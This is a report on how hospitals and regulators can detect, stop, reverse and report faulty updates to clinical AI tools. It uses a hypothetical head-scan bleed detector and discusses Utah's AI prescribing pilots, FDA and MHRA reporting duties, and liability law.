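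*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. This is a problem for audits because clinicians' answers partly depend on the tool they are supposed to check.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to the head-scan service. They mostly measure how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, and a missing flag may influence them less. They also include far more wrong answers than a good tool would give. Rare errors could be harder to catch, because clinicians have less reason to be suspicious.

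Evidence from real care is scarcer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. In 67 of those cases (58%), the advice also appeared in the final notes, so clinicians evidently did not filter out most of it. In 118 consultations, however, an existing risk was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the tool.

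A clinician who reads each of the tool's results is a weak substitute for a separate review. Reviewers should record their own answers before they see the tool's, because otherwise they may repeat the errors they are meant to find.

### Reviews in name only

At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, questioned the value of nominal human review, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). His example was an X-ray that a clinician must look at after an AI tool has interpreted it. In the outlet's account, a hospital that requires only a brief glance doesn't learn how often reviewers catch serious errors. It needs to decide what the reviewer should check and audit whether the check works.

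Schabacker's organisation has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, so it has a stake in better monitoring. His warning still fits the experiments on automation bias. A hospital can truthfully record that doctors approved every result and still not know whether those doctors would have caught a mistake.

The example service could test its reviewers by mixing 20 old scans, each with a confirmed bleed that the tool missed, into the pile for the next audit. If the reviewers find 18 of them, the service has some reason to trust a clean result from them, but it has little if they find only ten. Radiologists reading a long queue at three in the morning may do worse than reviewers who know they are taking part in an audit.

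### Utah's prescribing pilots

Two pilot programs in Utah are designed to reduce human review over time. Neither takes place in a hospital, and in both, the company that makes the AI also uses it to provide care. The state has relaxed some of its licensing rules to allow them.

In October 2026, Utah approved a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Physician checks loosen in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

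Counting patients treated without a serious prescribing error is a sensible way to build up evidence, but that evidence applies only to the version of the model that treated them. By the rule of three, 100 such patients would put the upper limit for the error rate at about 3%, and 500 would lower it to 0.6%. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient and continued the count, the new version would start with the lightest checks. If the weekly sample were 30 prescriptions, a sample with no serious errors would rule out only error rates above about 10%.

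Whether an update resets the stages depends on the pilot's safety protocol. The clauses on scope, safeguards and cybersecurity in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) do not require a reset. They require Nolla to follow the proposal and safety protocol attached to the agreement, and all parties must sign any amendment to the proposal. An update would bring back full physician approval only if the protocol or another term required it, or if the state and the company agreed to it. An explicit rule in the agreement's main clauses would be safer, since a company has little reason to volunteer for more checks.

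In the earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians are to review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to send the state monthly reports that give the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, separately for renewals it accepts and renewals it refuses. Separating the rates is good audit design because a single overall rate could hide many wrong refusals if the AI correctly accepts nearly every request. Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals can also harm patients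 in different ways.

The checks have loosened slowly. After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to a status note on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with clinicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate risk".

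Fierce Healthcare reports in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that results from the first five months suggested the system generally agreed with physicians. But the sample was small, and the company's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review, which matters because physicians who see the AI's decision before making their own may agree with it too readily, and the company's own physicians may have further reason to do so.

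Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state's AI office in April 2026 and strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. He is arguing for a physician's involvement in each decision, which a scheduled audit would not provide. Audits would still be needed even if a physician approved every prescription.

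### Whether every tool needs scheduled review

Some hospitals will want to rely on alerts for their low-risk tools, with good reason. If a hospital has 20 AI tools and staff review 100 cases a month for each, at three minutes a case, the reviews take 100 hours a month. When a tool only suggests appointment times and a receptionist can easily correct it, the time spent reviewing it would be more useful elsewhere. Alerts also detect outright breakdowns quickly, and human reviewers make mistakes too. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts lighter monitoring for lower-risk uses, so that the checks don't cancel out the time AI saves.

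This argument works only if the hospital has judged the risk correctly and the risk stays low. A note drafter could cause a patient's death by omitting a safety instruction, even though it may look like an administrative tool. The risk can also rise without any change to the software if staff start using a tool differently. If receptionists begin to use the suggested appointment times to decide who is most urgent, the tool is no longer low-risk, and no alert will fire.

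Hospitals have reason to review every tool on a schedule because they can't use alerts to find the tools that fail without triggering one. They may also not hear about an update, especially if the vendor or a foundation model company changes the software on a remote server. A scheduled audit takes place even if the hospital has had no alert or notice of an update. It also records normal performance, which makes a later decline much easier to prove.

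The weakness of reviewing tools when no alert has fired is that a hospital with limited staff will spread them too thinly. A reviewer with 20 tools to check may glance at a few cases for each and sign the form. The hospital would then have the nominal review that Schabacker described, and paperwork that makes everything look fine.

A more selective policy matches the amount of review to the risk and restarts close review after each update. The college recommends audits in proportion to clinical risk, and particular vigilance after changes to the model, the scanner or the image-processing software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest reviewing a model's behaviour on a schedule and after any change of model, data or version. They also suggest reviewing how staff use the tool soon after deployment and whenever the workflow changes.

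The main argument for restarting close review after an update is that evidence about the old version is weak evidence about the new one. If a vendor replaces the model in a bleed detector that has passed eight quarterly audits, those audits mostly describe software the hospital no longer uses. Close review right after the change also uses scarce staff time when a new fault is most likely.

Under this policy, a tool with monthly updates might never leave close review. The hospital can partly avoid this by exempting updates that leave every score on the reference set unchanged. The policy also does nothing about drift, which happens without an update and so doesn't restart the review, and it fails if nobody tells the hospital about a change.

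Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that there is limited evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients. They present their controls as safeguards for hospitals to test, and no trial they review compares these three policies directly. Still, setting the review schedule by risk and restarting it after updates seems the best of the three, provided that every tool that affects care also has a minimum schedule to cover drift and unannounced changes. For some tools, the minimum may be just a yearly check that staff still use the tool as intended and that its alerts still work.

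Hospitals should base the length of the closer review on the number of relevant cases, because a quiet hospital sees fewer of them in the same period than a busy one. The example service sees 160 bleeds in eight weeks. If radiologists and later diagnoses reveal every miss, it should find about 16 misses with a version as good as the old one and about 32 with the faulty one, which is a clear difference. A hospital with one bleed a week would need three years to collect as many cases and would probably have another update long before then, so it needs to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version.

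## Stopping, reversing and reporting a faulty update

Suppose the example head-scan service installed the faulty update eight weeks ago. Its radiologists have now found 32 bleeds that the tool missed, twice as many as they would expect from the old version. Most show the same thin layer of blood, and someone has to decide whether to keep the tool running tonight.

### Who may override, suspend and restore the tool

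Hospitals should settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool, Marcus Schabacker of ECRI argued in the November 2026 speech in which he questioned nominal review. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding a result immediately, suspending the tool across a unit, and judging when it is safe to use again. The example service could assign them like this:

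| Decision | Who makes it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Override one result | Any radiologist reading the scan | A way to correct the result and record why |
| Suspend the tool | The senior radiologist on duty, at any hour | Permission to act on suspicion, and an IT contact who can switch the tool off |
| Restore the tool | The radiologist in charge of the tool, advised by the clinical safety officer | Evidence that the fault has gone |

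If nobody has been named in advance to stop a faulty update, a fault noticed at 2 a.m. on a Sunday can easily last until Monday. The radiologist who notices it can't switch the software off. The on-call IT engineer can, but waits for a doctor's instruction because they don't know whether the emergency department relies on the software's flags. Naming the people responsible before an update goes live may also reveal that only the vendor can switch the tool off.

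Suspending a tool should require less proof than restoring it. The senior radiologist should be free to suspend it on a reasonable suspicion, even if that suspicion is sometimes wrong. The person who restores it should have test results showing that it works, and preferably shouldn't be the manager whose waiting times get longer while it is off.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that hospitals also agree in advance on what triggers each response. Under their template, if accuracy falls below a local limit, overall or in one group of patients, the hospital restricts the tool, investigates, and then revalidates, suspends or rolls it back. They give no universal limits, because the acceptable error rate depends on the tool's use and the hospital's staffing. The example service might set its limit at 28 missed bleeds in eight weeks, which the old version would almost never reach.

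### Whether to switch the tool off

Suspending the tool can leave patients worse off than keeping the faulty update running. The old version moved 18 of the 20 scans showing bleeds each week to the front of the queue, and the faulty one moves 16. With the tool off, all 20 stay in the normal order. If the service can't go back to the old version, it may do better to keep the faulty one running and have radiologists read the unflagged scans sooner.

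That reasoning fails if radiologists have come to treat an unflagged scan as normal, because the tool may then cause them to miss bleeds they would otherwise see. It also fails for a tool that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. The hospital should stop using such a tool at once.

Once the tool is off, everyone who relies on it has to know. A screen without flags looks the same whether the tool found nothing or never ran, so the screen should show a notice that the tool is off, and someone should call the emergency department.

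### When rollback works

Rollback is simplest when the software runs on the hospital's own servers and IT staff have kept the old version, its settings and a database it can still read. They should first check that the update caused the problem. If the new version does worse than the old one on the reference set, rolling back should help. If both versions do equally well on the reference set but badly on this month's scans, the cause is more likely to be a change made before the scans reach the AI. After the Scottish mammography upgrade, for example, reinstalling an earlier version of the AI would not have restored the original images, and the remedy was a new threshold.

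Rollback can also bring back problems that the update solved. If the update included a security fix, rolling back reopens the weakness, and IT staff may need to isolate the tool from the rest of the network until the vendor supplies the fix separately. If the tool measures lung nodules, staff also need to re-measure the nodules on scans that the faulty version processed.

A hospital may be unable to reverse an update to a tool that its vendor hosts. The vendor often runs one version for many customers, and the hospital has no copy of the old one. The vendor may not want to maintain the old version for a single customer, especially if the update helped the others. It may also be unable to maintain it if that version used a foundation model that another company has since retired. The hospital can then ask for a different threshold, stop sending the tool the kinds of case it gets wrong, or disconnect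 the tool.

Staff then need a way to work without the tool. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends that institutions define these downtime procedures, along with response times, escalation and how long to keep audit records. For the head scans, a radiologist could sort the queue by the symptoms on each request. Nurses could replace a sepsis score with a manual score based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure. Doctors who lose a note drafter have to write their own notes, so the clinic may need to book fewer patients.

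A written plan may be out of date or unworkable. Staff who joined after the tool arrived may never have done the job without it, so an occasional practice hour with the tool switched off would be worthwhile.

### Finding the patients already affected

Stopping the tool does not help patients it has already processed. In a look-back review, the hospital identifies everyone whose result came from the faulty version and checks whether any of them still need care.

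Over eight weeks, the example service's faulty version processed 8,000 scans and flagged 520. Radiologists read all 8,000, so their reports mention most of the bleeds the software missed. For those patients, staff check how long the scan waited and whether the delay affected treatment. Patients whose bleed the radiologist also missed are more urgent, because they may be at home without treatment.

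To find the 32 missed bleeds, the service can run the old version on the 7,480 unflagged scans. If the two versions differ as they did on the reference set, the old one will flag about 21 of the missed bleeds and up to 392 scans without a bleed, so radiologists will have at most about 410 scans to re-read. Neither version flags the other 11 bleeds, so the service has to find those through the original reports, repeat scans and later admissions.

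This only works if the service knows which version produced each result. The installation date isn't enough if the service introduced the update gradually. If it ran the new version on one of its two servers for the first fortnight, and each version processed about 1,000 scans, it would have to treat all 2,000 results as suspect unless each one carried a version number. With a hosted tool, the hospital may not know the installation date.

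A tool's version number alone may not explain a fault. Ardic and Dinc want traceable records to include the tool's configuration, its model history and the systems it depends on. Scanner software is one of those systems. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* followed 26 machines in the care of one medical physics department and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. One version had been in use for ten years. A look-back after an upstream change therefore needs the machine's software version for every image.

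Checking the notes that a faulty note drafter has already written requires the recordings. If the vendor deletes them after 30 days and the fault takes eight weeks to find, there will be no recording to check about half of the affected notes against.

### Returning the tool to use

The vendor's correction is another update, so it needs its own acceptance test. The missed bleeds found in the look-back are useful test cases, but the service should send the vendor only about half and keep the rest for that test.

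The radiologist in charge can restore the tool once it passes tests on both the cases the service held back and the full reference set. IT staff confirm the settings, and someone tells clinicians what went wrong and what has changed. Close review then restarts from week one.

### Where to report the fault

According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), vendors in the US must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Vendors generally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions.

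In Great Britain, the MHRA describes three routes for hospital staff to report a problem: the incident process the hospital set up under DCB0160, the vendor, and the regulator's Yellow Card website. A hospital that only uses the device has no duties under the device regulations when the device changes. The vendor must report an injury. To investigate it, the vendor needs the exact inputs and outputs, which the hospital can share only within the law on personal data.

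Vendors' duties in Great Britain became stricter on June 16, 2025, when the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 came into force. Vendors must now follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing evidence on how each device performs in use. They have 15 days to report most serious incidents, down from 30 under earlier guidance, and less time to report a death or a serious threat to public health. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents.

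The duty to report a rise suits the faulty update well, because no single missed bleed would stand out. But the vendor can detect a rise in missed bleeds only if hospitals report them. EU law also requires vendors to gather such evidence systematically, in proportion to the device's risk. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, lists missed lesions, drift and poor results in subgroups among the problems vendors should look for.

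### How often vendors recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the US. A recall there can be a correction, such as a software fix, that leaves the device in use. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that reached the market through a 510(k). At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

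*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors recalled 43 of 903 devices, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. They recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one, and 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

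Standalone software has no parts to crack or overheat, but its faults are also easier to miss and to correct without a recall, so concluding that it is safer would be a mistake. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that vendors had not labelled as recalls. If the head-scan vendor's next version fixes the fault that caused the missed bleeds, and the vendor describes the release as an improvement, the fix won't appear in a recall study.

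In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) counted 113 vendor-declared recalls, affecting 40 of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices, and attributed 75% of the recalls to software. Their examples include flipped images and software that could show another patient's scan during a comparison. For only one device is their example low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, the fault in the head-scan case.

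### Why reports rarely identify a bad update

Adverse event reports are even patchier. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, which concerned only 36 of the 691 devices. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices, but fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most concerned either a home blood glucose monitor or a laboratory system that identifies microbes, so they contain very little about tools that read scans. A large number of reports may also mean that a vendor is conscientious about reporting, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how often hospitals use each device.

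In the sample that Babic and colleagues studied, every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 73% didn't show whether a health professional had made the report. Without a date or location, an investigator can't work out which version the hospital was running. Each of the two reports classed as deaths either stated that the death was unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved.

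Even a complete report may not identify which version of a device was involved. Lin and colleagues matched reports to devices by authorisation number. But a vendor keeps the same number when it releases an update under a change control plan or decides that an update needs no new submission, so reports from before and after the update are grouped together. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, add that most regulators' databases don't mark which devices use AI, and usually store authorisations, adverse events and recalls separately. The same product may also have different names in different countries.

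Missed findings are especially hard to trace because the software usually gives no error message. If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist does too, the hospital may record a human mistake or never learn of the bleed. Babic and colleagues argue that drift and poor performance in one group of patients don't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction.

Vague reports can still be worth following up. Ren and colleagues found that vendors had recalled nine of the 18 devices with a report coded as "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885. These numbers are too small to show how strong the link is.

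Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that each AI incident report give the version, the input, the output, what the clinician did next and, where possible, how many cases the tool had processed. In the example service, the vendor would learn far more from "32 missed among 160 bleeds over eight weeks, on this version, at this threshold" than from 32 separate reports of a missed bleed.

### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

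American hospitals can also report errors and near misses involving AI to ECRI, which announced on August 25 that it was extending its free, confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover them (ECRI, 2026). ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the person who sent it, and warns vendors, hospitals and regulators about hazards. The network takes reports about AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so a hospital can report a note drafter even if the FDA doesn't regulate it.

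With the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, but so much uncertainty among people responsible for safety suggests that many errors are never reported.

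A reporting network depends on someone noticing an error. The FDA also wants to measure how devices perform in ordinary use, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to do so. Covington's *FDA requests public comment on real world evaluation* (2025) says the request sought practical ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. On November 18, 2026, Schabacker said the FDA had awarded ECRI a contract to help develop such a method, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He named no hospitals and gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) followed with a formal announcement on December 3.

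The most detailed account is a doctor's blog post, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). It reports that participating hospitals will form an advisory group and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, then publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start after that, full results can't appear before spring 2028. Yesil calls the project a nationwide system for monitoring AI in real time, but Schabacker described it more modestly, as a framework that hospitals would help to build.

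*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute think tank, notes that the FDA can order a vendor to collect data on a device already in use. But the FDA has said that this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely, so it has reason to seek outside help. Coleman and Pencina propose a voluntary registry in which hospitals with the same device pool summary results, so that an unusual result at one site stands out.

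Such a registry could reveal a bad update within weeks if hospitals recorded the tool's version with each result. Coleman and Pencina expect vendors to join to avoid device failures and lawsuits. Those reasons will probably persuade vendors that trust their products, but a vendor with a poor tool has more to lose from the comparison.

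## Who should be responsible for checking updates

Registries and reporting networks depend on somebody checking the tool and reporting what they find. The law already requires vendors and hospitals to do some of this, but many of the requirements apply only after somebody has noticed a change or a problem.

### Device law in Great Britain

In Great Britain, the vendor has the legal duty to manage changes to a medical device. The MHRA says that if a device starts to perform worse, the vendor must update it to bring its performance back to an acceptable or previously specified level. A hospital that only uses the device has no matching duty under device law, although DCB0160 applies to it in England.

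The regulator expects hospitals to help. The hospital and the vendor should agree on what performance and outcome data the hospital will routinely send, and the vendor may need more data after a major change. The hospital should also tell the vendor if it starts using the tool on a different group of patients, for example by sending children's head scans to a tool meant for adults. The vendor may need a new approval for that use and can't test it without knowing about it.

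This arrangement is weak because the vendor has the duty to correct a decline in the AI's performance, but the hospital has the diagnoses that would reveal it. The MHRA describes its advice to hospitals as best practice, not a legal requirement. Hospitals still owe their patients reasonable care under negligence law, but that law is usually enforced after someone has been hurt.

### Hospitals' duties under the EU AI Act

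The EU's AI Act places duties directly on hospitals, which it calls deployers. They apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. The hospital must:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- assign oversight of the tool to people with the training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls suit the tool's purpose
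- monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions, and inform the vendor where relevant
- suspend the tool, and tell the vendor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months

The duty to monitor applies even without an alert or a complaint, so it goes further than British device law. But the monitoring is based on the vendor's instructions. If the instructions for the head-scan tool mention only late or missing results, a hospital could follow them carefully and never measure how many bleeds the tool misses. The rule on logs has a similar limit, because the vendor of a hosted tool may hold the logs itself.

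These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's original timetable would apply them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year. Under the Commission's separate proposal to reform the Medical Device Regulation, the Act's high-risk rules would not apply directly to medical devices. A hospital should therefore not rely on the Act to determine who checks its tools.

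### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly covers software and AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless.

The vendor remains liable for defects introduced by updates under its control. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. A company whose component makes the product defective can be liable too, and this could include the maker of a foundation model. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the vendor's control can take on the manufacturer's liability for it.

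Older tools stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. An update that counts as a substantial modification may bring an older tool under the new rules, but courts will have to decide which updates qualify.

Proving that an update caused harm would still be difficult. On the example head-scan service's reference set, the faulty new version missed 40 bleeds, 26 of which the old version had found. So if the new version missed a patient's bleed, there is roughly a 65% chance that the old version would have flagged it. The hospital could find out by running the old version on that patient's scan, but only if somebody had kept a copy. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases, but these powers don't help much if nobody recorded which version read the scan.

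### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the US, liability depends mainly on state law, and few courts have decided cases about clinical AI. A patient can sue a clinician for failing to meet the professional standard of care. A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as failing to maintain its equipment. A patient can also sue the vendor over a defective product, but courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

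A manufacturer's liability also depends on how its device reached the market. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state claims over devices with premarket approval. Manufacturers have much less protection for devices cleared through a 510(k), which make up more than 96% of AI devices, according to American Hospital Association figures reported by 24x7, a magazine for medical equipment managers.

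Vendors may have another defence, the learned intermediary rule. It can protect a vendor that told the doctor about a device's risks, because the doctor then decided the device suited the patient. Coleman and Pencina argue that the rule would not apply to complex AI that is hard to explain, because the doctor can't assess all of its risks. This is a prediction about how courts will reason, but it seems especially persuasive for an unannounced update, because a radiologist who doesn't know the model has changed has made no decision about the new version.

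The clinician may be the easiest person to blame. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" position in which doctors answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. In the head-scan example, a patient whose bleed went unnoticed would probably complain about the radiologist's report. The radiologist's lawyer might never learn that the software had changed eight weeks earlier.

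Accreditation adds some pressure on hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on AI. They advise hospitals to set up governance for AI, monitor the quality of their tools after deployment, and report safety events confidentially. A court could still treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does, which would weaken a hospital's defence that its software sent no alert.

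### How a silent failure falls between these duties

Most of these parties act in response to an event. A vendor tests a tool after changing its design and investigates after a complaint. A hospital investigates after an alert, and a clinician after seeing a doubtful result.

The vendor, the radiologists and the hospital could all miss the faulty head-scan update. It passed the vendor's test, adds no false flags for radiologists to complain about, and takes about 11.5 weeks on average to trigger an alert on the hospital's three-sigma chart.

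Individual radiologists have little chance of noticing either. If ten of them share the work equally, each reads a scan with a bleed that the tool missed about once every five weeks with the old version and about once every two and a half weeks with the new one. Even a radiologist who finds every bleed and checks the tool's answer each time would need months to be sure that anything had changed.

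During those weeks, the vendor, the hospital and the radiologists may all have followed their usual procedures. After an upstream change or drift, the vendor may have no design change to prompt a test.

Vendors in Great Britain and the EU have a continuing duty to collect evidence about devices in use, which partly closes the gap. But a vendor that receives no diagnoses from hospitals will mostly be analysing complaints, and the duty doesn't cover software that isn't a medical device.

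### Four questions for any proposal

Any proposal to close this gap has to answer four questions:

- Who can see the failure?
- Who can fix it?
- Who can afford the check?
- Who has a reason to hide the result?

In the head-scan example, the hospital can detect the failure because it has the tool's flags and the patients' diagnoses. The vendor could detect it sooner if many hospitals sent it their counts. Only the vendor can correct the model, though the hospital can change the threshold or have radiologists read unflagged scans sooner. The vendor can also spread the cost of a test across all its customers.

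A vendor that reports a faulty update may lose sales or have to announce a recall, and a hospital that reports one may face lawsuits from patients it has already treated. A regulator may also be reluctant to draw attention to a fault in a device it authorised. So it is risky to give any one of them sole control of both the check and the publication of its result.

### What hospitals and doctors told the FDA

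The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI left open who should monitor a device after release. *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a blog post from Medmarc, an insurer of life science companies, notes that the paper would not necessarily make the developer solely responsible, and names health institutions, payers and standards bodies as others who might share the responsibility.

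The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely different advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. RAPS also reported on an FDA advisory panel whose members debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for generative AI devices. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. One speaker, the informatics professor Peter Elkin, thought that local governance probably mattered more than national governance.

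In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

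The American Hospital Association sent its own recommendations on October 19, 2026, according to a news listing from AHA (2025). It had already addressed monitoring in a letter dated December 1, 2025, on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organisations (AHA, 2025). That letter responded to an earlier FDA request about all AI devices, which drew more than 100 comments.

The association asked the FDA to develop standards for vendors to measure their devices after release, MedTech Dive reports. Vendors' duties would range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. In its letter, the association said that many AI systems are "black boxes" whose flaws hospitals struggle to identify, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor them. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not surgeons or other clinicians, to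 do the monitoring.

The case for making vendors responsible is that they can fix faults and can afford to look for them. A small hospital can't retrain a model, and it would be wasteful for thousands of hospitals to employ statisticians to test the same product. But the vendor would be judging its own product. It also can't count missed bleeds without the hospital's diagnoses, so the hospital will have work to do even if the law makes the vendor responsible.

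The association also wanted the new standards to exclude administrative AI and some decision support, arguing that monitoring low-risk tools would divert attention from more dangerous ones. Excluding appointment scheduling is sensible, but the standards may also exclude note drafters, the AI that American hospitals use most. If neither the FDA nor the vendor has to monitor a note drafter, only the hospital is left to do it.

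According to 24x7, the association proposed streamlining clearance by letting vendors submit detailed plans for monitoring after release, with extra controls where appropriate. This could give vendors a reason to agree to look for faults. The FDA would have to enforce the plans after clearance, because vendors would already have their reward.

### What device makers and business groups want

Device makers favour existing rules. In the earlier round of comments, the trade group AdvaMed told the FDA that its quality-system regulations already provide "robust mechanisms" for validating designs and monitoring devices after release. It argued that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed had already taken a similar position on generative AI. The American College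 of Radiology disagreed, arguing that the FDA needed to update its pathways for the new technology.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which don't change on their own, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after release. In its view, models that keep learning in use could justify special measures.

The distinction is a reasonable guide to one kind of risk, but a poor reason to stop monitoring. The Scottish mammography tool had not changed when a scanner upgrade roughly tripled the number of women it would have recalled. The veterans' risk algorithm used a fixed formula, and the meaning of its high-risk label still shifted during the pandemic. A locked model also changes completely when the vendor replaces it.

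Judged by the four questions, the makers' position has a clear advantage in cost, because makers already run quality systems. But these rely heavily on the makers' own tests and on customer complaints, and neither caught the faulty head-scan update.

The US Chamber of Commerce commented on the 2026 paper. Its members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems, so it represents several parties that might have to check updates. The FDA had proposed assessing risk on two scales: how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach but does not want a device's position on the scales to automatically decide its legal class or route to market (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

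The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually with risk. If a small difference in how the FDA describes a device led to a much heavier burden, companies might design products to stay just below the threshold for stricter requirements. The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider errors in both directions, because sending too many patients for urgent care does harm, as does sending too few.

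These are good points about how much checking a device needs, but they don't show who should do it. The Chamber also wants the assessment to consider any person who reviews the output before it affects the patient, including that person's qualifications. This could make the head-scan tool look fairly safe, since a radiologist reads every scan. But if radiologists gradually start treating unflagged scans as normal, the tool has more influence than the assessment assumed. The vendor can't see this happening, so someone at the hospital has to report it.

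In a letter to the FDA about generative AI, the technology trade group CTA acknowledged that few protocols exist for deciding who should monitor these tools after deployment, and how. It prefers partnerships between the agency, developers and healthcare organisations to burdensome mandates. A partnership can divide the work well, but without a contract or rule, any partner can leave when money is short.

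### What patient advocates want

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also commented on the 2026 paper. Some patient advocates had already given detailed views on monitoring in the earlier round.

Andrea Downing, who leads the patient rights group the Light Collective, told the FDA that patients experience an AI error as extra visits and tests, distress, or confusion about why their care plan has changed. She wanted evaluations to count these burdens. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wrote that "approval is not the finish line" and asked that companies disclose when they update their models and that patients know how AI affects their care.

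Patients have the least reason to hide a failure, and they may notice harms that hospital charts don't record. For example, a patient may be the first to see that a drafted note lists a medicine she stopped taking years ago. But a patient with an undetected bleed can't know that the previous version of the model would have flagged it. Patients also can't fix the model or afford to test it, so their reports can supplement technical checks but can't replace them.

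Public notices of updates would help, even though most patients would never read them, because journalists, researchers and other hospitals would. A vendor would find it harder to describe a worse version as an improvement if outsiders could compare its published results with the previous version's.

### The Paragon Health Institute's proposal

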